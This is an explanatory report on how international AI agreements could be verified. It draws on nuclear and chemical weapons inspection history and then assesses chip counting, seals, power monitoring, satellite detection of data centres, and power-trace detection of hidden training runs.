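The secret at an enrichment plant is the gas centrifuge itself. It spins uranium gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall and the gas at the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants pipe large numbers of them together into cascades. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to 5% for a power station or to 90% for a bomb.

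Governments had good reason to keep centrifuge designs secret. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, which used them to build the bomb. The IAEA also recruits from nearly 100 countries, and if its inspectors learned how to build a good centrifuge, inspections might help nuclear weapons spread. Under early ideas for safeguards, inspectors would therefore never enter the cascade hall, where the centrifuges run, and would instead weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium outside it.

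That would catch an operator who removed declared uranium, but it might miss one who brought in undeclared uranium or repiped the machines to produce weapons-grade material. Such disputes, above all over access to sensitive areas, kept the states and inspectorates from agreeing on an approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). The project that ended the deadlock brought together six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany), the IAEA, and Euratom, the European inspectorate. They compared strategies with different degrees of access to the halls, and by 1983 they had agreed on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access.

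Limited-frequency unannounced access applies to centrifuge plants that declare an enrichment level of no more than 5%. Between four and twelve times a year, depending on the plant's size, inspectors on site can ask without warning to enter the cascade hall, and the operator must let them in within two hours. That gives the operator enough time to cover a sensitive component or put away documents, but far too little to rebuild the piping of a cascade.

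Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route. They check the pipes, valves and connection points for changes that would allow higher enrichment, and measure radiation from the pipes to confirm that the uranium in them is not highly enriched. They can also apply seals. The centrifuge casings stay closed, so inspectors do not see the rotors or bearings, the parts that someone copying the design would most want to study.

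Surprise matters because a violation could be brief, as a rough calculation shows. Enrichment capacity is measured in separative work units, and the compromise covered plants with a capacity of up to a million units a year. Producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, which the largest of these plants could supply in about two days if the operator could use the whole plant. Reconfiguring the cascades would take longer, but the whole violation might last only a few weeks. If inspectors make twelve visits at random over a year, the chance that at least one falls within any given week is only about one in five.

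Since the 1990s, inspectors have also used a simpler technique, wiping surfaces with cotton cloth and sending it to a laboratory that can measure the enrichment of single dust particles. These particles can remain in a hall long after the operator has restored the pipes, so inspectors no longer have to arrive during the violation. The drawback for the host is that dust can also reveal past work unrelated to the agreement. Computation leaves no such dust, which is one reason AI proposals depend so heavily on logs and special hardware.

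The six countries' compromise set a general rule, which still had to be turned into a specific route through each hall. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations about the IAEA's work, a participant recalls that he was still negotiating over the project with the British, Dutch and Americans in 1985. Governments have barely begun to discuss access to AI facilities, and this history suggests that they could agree on the principle of inspection years before the first inspection takes place.

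### Managed access

Both methods apply to declared plants. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly next to buildings that the IAEA visited regularly. Baker found that the older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. Some of these places have nothing to do with nuclear material, so their owners had new reasons to worry about secrets.

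The protocol provides for managed access, which lets the host ask for special arrangements to keep information useful to bomb-makers from spreading, to meet safety and security rules, or to protect commercially sensitive information. These arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to obtain credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The preamble to the version that the UK government (2024) published also requires the agency to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and to keep its activities to the minimum consistent with their purpose.

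The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is more explicit about what managed access means. It lists measures that a host may take during a challenge inspection:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- putting covers over sensitive equipment, stores and displays
- logging off computers and switching off instruments that show data
- restricting chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
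- letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas.

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. If it will not open a room, for example, it might let inspectors take samples from the room's drain. As with the covered objects in railcars at Votkinsk, it is largely up to the host to show that what it hides is not a violation.

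The OPCW's portable instruments can identify many substances, so a full analysis could reveal a company's unpatented product. To prevent this, inspectors can run the instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample only with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only matches. The plant's operator can watch the analysis. Harack and colleagues aim for the same effect with their proposed jointly verified data centre for AI checks.

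Other items would transfer badly to AI. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects business data and leaves the reactors and tanks in view, but at a data centre it would hide the information inspectors want. Managed access works best when the secrets and the evidence are in different places, and at an AI company they are often in the same files.

Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at its own military sites around 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention was complete, and concluded that hosts could usually protect secrets while still showing compliance. The result is encouraging, though the British officials on both sides presumably trusted each other more than adversaries would.

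The United States and China have less experience hosting nuclear inspectors than most countries. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they accept IAEA safeguards only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. According to the IAEA's glossary, the agency's planning for such states must consider that they may withdraw material from safeguards without notifying it. The chemical treaty applies to them on the same terms as other countries. But the American law that implements it allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty itself contains no such exception.

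### The right to refuse an inspector

Every regime discussed so far gives the host some control over who inspects it. Under the standard IAEA agreement, the agency proposes an inspector and the state has 30 days to respond. Under the Additional Protocol, the state has three months, and silence counts as acceptance. A state can also withdraw its consent later. The Chemical Weapons Convention is similar, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host can no longer remove anyone from that inspection's team.

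These rules exist because a host may reasonably fear that some inspectors also work for an intelligence service. Events in Iraq in the 1990s later strengthened that fear. The rules also let the host remove inspectors who know too much. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's most experienced group for the country. Syria refused a visa to an OPCW expert in 2022 or shortly before. According to Arab News' *Syria accused of flouting Chemical Weapons Convention at UN*, Syria's ambassador justified the refusal by accusing the expert of a "lack of objectivity and professionalism".

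The main protection against hosts abusing their right to refuse inspectors is political. If refusals make inspection impossible, the head of the agency can refer the matter to its governing body. A single refusal rarely seems worth a confrontation, but it can deprive the agency of an inspector's years of knowledge about a site. The loss would probably be worse in AI, because few people could tell whether a training log looked wrong, and a host could identify and exclude the best of them.

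### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

On paper, the challenge inspection is the strongest tool in the chemical treaty. Any member state can demand one at any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so even a great power would find it hard to block one.

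The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can then negotiate over the perimeter and wait up to 108 hours after they arrive before letting them inside. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. This delay may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because chemical traces are hard to remove and munitions are hard to move unseen, but an AI company could delete a great deal of data in four and a half days.

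OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that, as of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty entered into force. That seems to have remained true through November 2026, despite a case that appears very well suited to a challenge inspection.

In September 2026, The Washington Post described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions in Sudan and two sites linked to making and testing them, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Experts the newspaper consulted found the documents credible but said only access to sites and witnesses could settle the question. Sudan denies using chemical weapons. It sat on the Executive Council that was considering the allegations, and will lose its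 seat in May 2027.

States have so far relied on a milder part of the same treaty article, which lets them ask another state for clarification. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* notes that by July 2025 Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent such requests and Sudan had responded. Britain then called on Sudan to carry out the investigation it had promised, which left Sudan to investigate accusations against itself. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 23 November 2026 that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help to look into the reports.

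The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded governments that the Secretariat, the organization's staff, cannot initiate any investigation. A government has to make an accusation first, and it has several reasons not to. It may have to reveal intelligence to say where to look. If the inspectors find nothing, because the site is innocent or because the host has cleaned it up, the accused state can claim to be cleared. The accused state may also retaliate with a challenge of its own. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari stress in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states also hold back when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. They suggest that, in an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government would have to make the accusation.

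Another explanation is that governments found easier ways to get what they wanted. The OPCW's update cites operations that states had requested by other routes in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The new Syrian government, which replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024, has cooperated in visits to undeclared sites. OPCW staff asked the Syrian authorities to leave undeclared items where they were until Syria could provide safe conditions for inspectors. The inspectors then visited a military base in January 2026 and found 14 large storage containers (OPCW, 2026).

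Cooperation of this kind depends on a willing host, which Assad's government was not. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that states should have demanded a challenge inspection after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. It is hard to know whether this would have achieved much, but a refusal would at least have been an open breach of the treaty.

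The procedure can deter violations without being used only if governments believe that someone might request an inspection. It may have done so in the first years, but Syria's repeated use of chemical weapons while a member of the treaty suggests that its government did not believe this. A right to demand inspections of AI facilities can also fall out of use if the first demand is too difficult to make. Routine visits avoid this problem because they don't imply an accusation.

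### Staff, workload and cost

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates are both small. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its safeguards department has about 870 staff, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Spread evenly, this would be about 50 days per inspector and 11 days per site.

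Continuous presence is therefore the exception. If the Rokkasho plant used its full allowance of 2,700 inspector-days, it would take up time equal to nearly a fifth of the IAEA's field effort worldwide. The regular safeguards budget has been about €150 million a year in the 2020s, or more than €10,000 for each day in the field, including laboratories, equipment and analysis at headquarters. This is cheap compared with a large AI data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to placing resident observers in a few dozen of them.

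Finding inspectors could be harder. The OPCW has only about 100. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at both agencies at $80,000 to $130,000. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which brings in new people but, the agency says, makes it hard to keep enough specialists. In November 2024 member states allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and it says this has noticeably helped.

Many governments have also neglected the practical arrangements for short-notice inspections. By May 2025, a quarter of the OPCW's member states had not arranged the two-year visas that inspectors need, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for the teams. Funding is also uncertain. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying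 chemical weapons.

The IAEA's workload keeps growing as more countries turn to nuclear power, the head of its safeguards department said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Remote monitoring has handled part of the increase. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. Cameras and sensors reduce travel and are less intrusive than a person, but they work only as long as the host leaves them in place. In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove 27 of its cameras.

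## What could people on site establish about a data centre's chips?

Inspectors inside a declared data centre could use existing tools to establish how many AI chips it holds, whether they are the ones the host declared, and whether they stay there. However, even a perfect count would not reveal chips the host keeps in another building.

### Counting chips against a declaration

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech scheme in which each country reports the data centres that house AI chips and lists the chips in a registry, which it updates whenever a chip is sold or moved. Inspectors then visit and ask to see a random sample of the listed chips. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors also confirm that the data centre uses only approved chip models and that its total computing power is below any agreed limit. Inspectors could check both using a reliable list of the chips and their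 types.

A printed serial number is weak proof of identity, because a host could put the same number on a less powerful chip and use the real chip elsewhere. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip would be stronger proof. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would resist a state that could take the chip apart in a laboratory. They estimate that developing secure identifiers would take one to three years.

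Checking chips listed in the registry reveals missing and swapped chips, but not unlisted ones. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks and rooms at random and compare the chips there with the registry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design during construction, so that the host cannot build a hidden room for an undeclared cluster.

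### How many checks a sample needs

The largest data centres hold 100,000 chips or more, so inspectors would usually check a sample. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a host has altered a fraction f of its racks. Inspectors open n racks at random and recognise every alteration they look at. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the host has altered 1% of the racks, inspectors need about 298 checks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If it has altered 0.1%, they need about 2,994 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of racks altered. If each check takes half an hour, 298 checks take about 19 inspector-days and 2,994 take about 187, nearly four times the number of days an IAEA inspector spends in the field in a year.

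The formula assumes a large stock. In a hall with 1,000 racks, 0.1% is one rack, and inspectors would have to open 950 racks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at catching widespread cheating than at finding a single altered rack.

How small a fraction matters depends on how many chips a violation requires. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked this out for large training runs. The formula for training compute gives the minimum number of chips. With the chip speed he assumed, 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days needs at least

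10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400 × 30) ≈ 3,900 chips

If a host with a million declared chips secretly moved about 3,900 of them (0.39%) to another site, inspectors would need to check about 775 chips for a 95% chance of noticing. If the host had ten million chips and moved the same number, they would need to check nearly 7,800. Shavit found that in his own scheme, where inspectors look for traces of a forbidden training run in the chips' memory, the number of chips to inspect is also roughly a fixed share of the whole stock, and that share falls as the run gets larger.

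These figures are optimistic because they assume that inspectors recognise every alteration they look at. If inspectors recognise only half, they need about twice as many checks. They also have to choose the sample themselves. Baker proposed that inspectors name the chips by their identifiers and the operator then provide access to them, with visits at short notice and random times. Otherwise, a host with several data centres could drive a few hundred genuine chips to whichever one the inspectors were about to visit.

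### Seals and cameras between visits

A count of chips is valid only for the day inspectors make it. To keep it valid for longer, they could put IAEA-style seals on the racks, each with its own identifier so that the host cannot replace a broken seal unnoticed.

Seals would be harder to use in a data centre, where technicians need to open racks to replace faulty parts. Each repair would break a seal, and unless an inspector attended, the seals would soon be of little use. Resident inspectors could watch the repair and reseal the rack the same day, which is a practical argument for having them. Seals also have to withstand a state's best forgers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring equipment for existing data centres, requires guards, access controls and inspections to make sure that the monitoring devices are correctly installed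 and wired, rather than relying only on seals or on keys inside chips.

Cameras would cover the repairs and everything else that happens between visits. Data centres already have cameras, but it would be new for inspectors to control some of them. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own and point them at the chips to confirm that nobody adds, removes or modifies any. The cameras could also show whether someone has changed the cables between racks, which matters for some methods of working out what the chips are doing.

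Inspectors would still have to visit the cameras. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that hosts could stage a remote video inspection or fake the feed with AI. Baker and colleagues therefore want cameras that would reveal tampering and that inspectors check in person. They class cameras, design checks and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplements to other methods, because they judge each to be either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent.

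### The gate of a data centre

Portal monitoring looks easier to set up at a data centre than it was at Votkinsk. Data centres already have fences, guards and few entrances, and Scher and Thiergart think these will probably be enough if both sides can monitor them.

But an AI chip on its circuit board fits in a rucksack, so inspectors could not let nearly all traffic through unchecked, as they did at Votkinsk. They would have to search vans, toolboxes and staff bags, or use airport-style scanners. Full racks are easier to spot because they can weigh more than a tonne, so a portal would be much better at catching a host that moves whole racks than one that moves a few chips at a time.

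Legitimate traffic would also be heavier. If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre needed replacing each year, about 14 would leave and 14 would arrive every day, and each exchange would be an opportunity to swap a chip. Every few years the owner would replace all the chips with newer ones. Unlike at Votkinsk, inspectors would also have to check deliveries, because undeclared chips coming in would matter as much as declared chips going out. If the chips had secure identifiers, much of this could be routine. Inspectors would scan each chip at the gate and check the registry to see whether it belonged there.

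The bigger difference is that a data centre's valuable product leaves by cable, so guards at the gate would miss it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes extending the checks at the gate to the cables with taps, devices that copy the traffic for analysis. Because much less data crosses a data centre's boundary than moves between the chips inside, Cankaya estimates that tapping the boundary would initially cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, though tapping the internal traffic would be much harder.

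### Power and cooling

Inspectors can check for undeclared chips without finding them individually by comparing the power the declared chips should use with the power the building draws. Scher and Thiergart put the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. If a site declares that many H100s and its meter shows 160 MW, the host has to explain the other 30 MW.

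Comparing a data centre's power use with the amount predicted for its declared chips gives only an approximate check. If inspectors can predict consumption to within 5%, the margin at a 130 MW data centre is 6.5 MW, enough to run 5,000 undeclared H100s. A host could hide more by running its declared chips below full power. Many buildings also mix old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers, which makes the comparison difficult.

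Cooling is a useful second measurement because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Water that flows at 1,000 litres a second and warms by 10°C carries away about 42 MW of heat. An inspector who compares the heat removed with the electricity meter's reading could notice a generator or power line that bypasses the meter, unless the host had also built a separate cooling system.

Power readings are most convincing for chips that are supposed to be switched off. Idle chips in a rack look much like working ones, but a rack that draws no power cannot compute. Scher and Thiergart mention taking the chips out of the racks and stacking them on a table, where a camera could confirm that they were not in use.

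### How ready the methods are

Researchers have rated most of these methods, though on different scales. Scher and Thiergart rated each method's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to prepare. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates methods "high" if they face no technological hurdles and "low" if they lack even a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses four grades, from currently deployable to speculative.

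| Method | What it would show | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips are present | Scher and Thiergart: high, under 1 year. Barnett and colleagues: high. Ansari: deployable now |
| Seals and other signs of tampering | Nobody has opened or altered the equipment | Scher and Thiergart: high, 1–5 years |
| Continuous monitoring by cameras or inspectors | Chips stay in place between counts | Barnett and colleagues: high |
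| Portal monitoring | Chips do not enter or leave unnoticed | Scher and Thiergart: high, under 2 years |
| Power monitoring | No large undeclared load | Ansari: deployable now, for coarse checks |
| Remote location checks | A chip is roughly where the host says | Scher and Thiergart: high, 2–4 years. Ansari: near-term in software. Barnett and colleagues: low |

The agreement on counting is weaker evidence than it looks because the ratings are not independent. Scher co-wrote two of the papers, and Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues to support his rating. The ratings are also judgements from the literature about technology, not results of trials against a host that was trying to cheat. Still, the conclusion is plausible, since people count valuable equipment in warehouses every day. Labour is the more serious constraint. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too costly for routine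 export enforcement, and would reserve them for high-risk shipments.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Everything so far assumes that inspectors know which building to visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for monitoring data centres, acknowledges that it does not deal with data centres unknown to the other side. It calls this a very important problem and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical.

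Sales records are the best place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

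The million missing chips are only about 5% of the total, but 1% of them would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had traced only about 15% of the chips to specific facilities, though it was looking only for large facilities.

Governments can find out more about chips in their own territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the coalition plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states examine distributors' financial records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a large monitored data centre and use them remotely. This would shorten the list of places to inspect, but a rival state would still have to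 trust the government that compiled the list.

#### What satellites can and cannot show

Satellite images do not depend on the host's honesty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested ordinary commercial images on two known sites, including a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame seems to have neared completion only around August.

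The other site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 chips. Aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permission for 15. A satellite image that October, after public complaints, showed 12. Analysts at Epoch AI estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 MW from its visible cooling equipment. The published figure was 300 MW.

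The turbine count shows that outsiders can catch a company exceeding a limit on large outdoor equipment. The power estimate is much less useful for counting chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 200 MW would run about 150,000 chips and 500 MW about 385,000, and the gap between those figures is larger than the number of chips xAI actually had there. Inspectors inside the building could establish the number in days.

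Both tests also started with a known address. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown. Heat-sensing satellites may help. A commercial one launched in March 2026 can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, but the study did not test such images.

A data centre's size largely determines whether a search can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. An automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and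 Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on that single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes no concealment. If sites are concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Even people who look for data centres full-time expect to miss some. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that many sites under 100 MW could together provide a significant amount of AI computing. Epoch AI was talking about the United States, where companies publish permits and plans that a secretive government would not.

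#### Power records and short-notice visits

Electricity records can point to data centres that satellites miss, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night while most offices and shops do not. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so there would be many false matches. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A host could also avoid the grid by putting its chips inside a power station or using its own generator. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy operates about 100 reactors, each producing tens to hundreds of MW.

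*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many inspections it would take to check suspicious buildings for hidden clusters. In one case, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP uses three hidden clusters of 1,024 chips each. If inspectors always recognise a cluster when they enter the right building, they need 538 inspections a year. If they succeed three times out of four, they need 717, and if they succeed half the time, 1,300. All three figures are far above the 18 inspections a year allowed under New START.

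The calculation may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that each visit has an independent chance of success. A cluster that is well hidden from one team will probably be well hidden from the next, and no number of visits will find one that is perfectly hidden. Short-notice visits therefore seem most useful for following up a specific lead, such as a tip from an electrician or a delivery that does not match any declared site. They would also make hiding more expensive. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellite detection, and then has to hire one of the few companies able to build it, whose staff might reveal the project.

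### Smuggled chips and scattered computing

Smuggled chips may never enter the registry. Ansari notes that buyers have already evaded American export controls by sending chips through third countries. Customs data can sometimes expose such routes, for example when a country imports far more chips than its known data centres could use, but following up is harder. Avellar reported in July 2026 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, was struggling with a small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million requested for 2027 would not be enough to solve this.

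Remote location checks could help inspectors decide where to go. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. Avellar suggests using such checks as a first line of detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. But a chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, which is where smugglers are likely to divert it. The checks also cannot locate older chips without a secure key, or chips whose new owner disconnects them from the internet.

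The other difficulty is that a host could split a training run among many sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a state that needs 100,000 H100s spreads them over 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, so it is below the size at which satellites are known to be reliable. Splitting the run might add 30% to its cost, which a government could easily afford. By April 2026, when Ansari wrote, companies had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, so they do not prove that a frontier run split this way would work as well, but an inspectorate could not safely assume that it would fail.

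Tracking new chips from the factory would at least stop the hidden stock from growing. Fewer than two dozen plants make advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret factories will remain infeasible in the coming years. If so, a host could cheat only with chips it had hidden before the agreement began, and these would wear out and fall behind newer chips. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a hidden stock could become more dangerous every year even as its chips aged, and inspectors at the declared sites could not detect the change.

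## Could they tell what the chips are being used to train?

A rack of AI chips looks much the same whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. An inspector who walked through the hall every day for a year could be certain that no chip had left and still not know what any of them had computed. Inspectors need instruments to find that out. Most of their work would be installing the instruments, reading them, and making sure that the host's technicians don't tamper with them.

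### What the arithmetic allows

To estimate what a data centre could have trained, inspectors need to know how many useful operations its chips perform each second. That number depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that goes to useful work.

Take a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that runs at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

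10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Inspectors can count the chips and look up their top speed, but they have to get the utilisation from the host or an instrument. At 20% utilisation, the same run would take 58 days.

In a year, this data centre could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for twelve runs of 10^26 operations each. A chip count therefore cannot show that the host stayed under a ceiling of that size. Scher and Thiergart describe a way around this called compute accounting. The host keeps a register of what every chip did, inspectors check it, and the host then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 8% of the data centre's yearly computing, so if inspectors could confirm that 95% of the year's computing was harmless, they would have ruled out a hidden run of that size at the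 site.

### The host's own records

Data centres already keep most of the records that such a register needs. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they log which chips each customer used, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates these records as usable now. A month-long job on 100,000 chips would be hard to overlook in them. But each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out chips that AI developers own. The host also writes the records and can describe a forbidden job as something else, so other evidence has to confirm them.

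Inspectors can at least prevent a host from rewriting its logs later without being detected. Each day the host gives them a hash of that day's log, a short string of characters computed from the log that changes completely if anyone alters the log. Inspectors can't learn the log's contents from the hash, but if they later ask for the log, they can use the hash to check that the host has not changed it.

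*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for all data entering or leaving a data centre. Devices on the cables would hash the traffic, and the host would store the originals. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the host would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the host had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing this, however much traffic there was. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had made.

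This is still a design, and a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The device would monitor only the data centre's boundary, so a host could still do a forbidden training run inside, although it would struggle to get the finished model out over the monitored cables.

### Recognising training from the power supply

A chip's electric current rises and falls differently in training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly process examples, exchange results and update the weights. In inference, they first process the user's request, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, and then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which mostly keeps their memory busy. Inspectors could record the current with a sensor clamped around the supply cable, without access to the host's software.

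Programs that sort such recordings do well when nobody tries to fool them. Ansari cites classifiers that used data on power, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in a cooperative setting. Two experiments in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, added operators who tried to hide their training. Both taught a program with labelled examples of training and other work, and in both the program often missed some disguises that it had not been taught.

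Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by training a program only on declared work and having it raise an alarm at anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran a small language model, did training or sat idle. Sometimes the training was hidden among declared inference. The program checked the recording in five-second windows. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes.

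| Test | What it measured | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by a chip | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model types | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip itself, on nine chip types | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one chip | 0.6% of inference windows wrongly flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |

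The last row looks best partly because Kimpson did not test the kind of disguise that defeated the other two programs, and the operator in his experiment did not adapt to the detector. He also used a model of 168 million weights on a single chip, while a frontier run spreads a far larger model over thousands of chips. But the experiment does show that inspectors gain a great deal when the host has to declare its work in advance, because they only have to recognise that something is not on the list rather than imagine every way of hiding a training run.

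False alarms would be a problem in a large data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 sensors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and should set off many sensors together. The rate is very uncertain, though. The chip was idle for almost all of those hours and answered requests for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was answering requests, but that part of the test was so short that the true rate during such work could be as high as six an hour.

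The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If it omits a kind of work that the host does legitimately, the monitor usually sounds an alarm almost constantly, so inspectors know that something is wrong. If the host trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can come to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. A minute or two of training in the wrong part of the reference was enough to hide one type of run.

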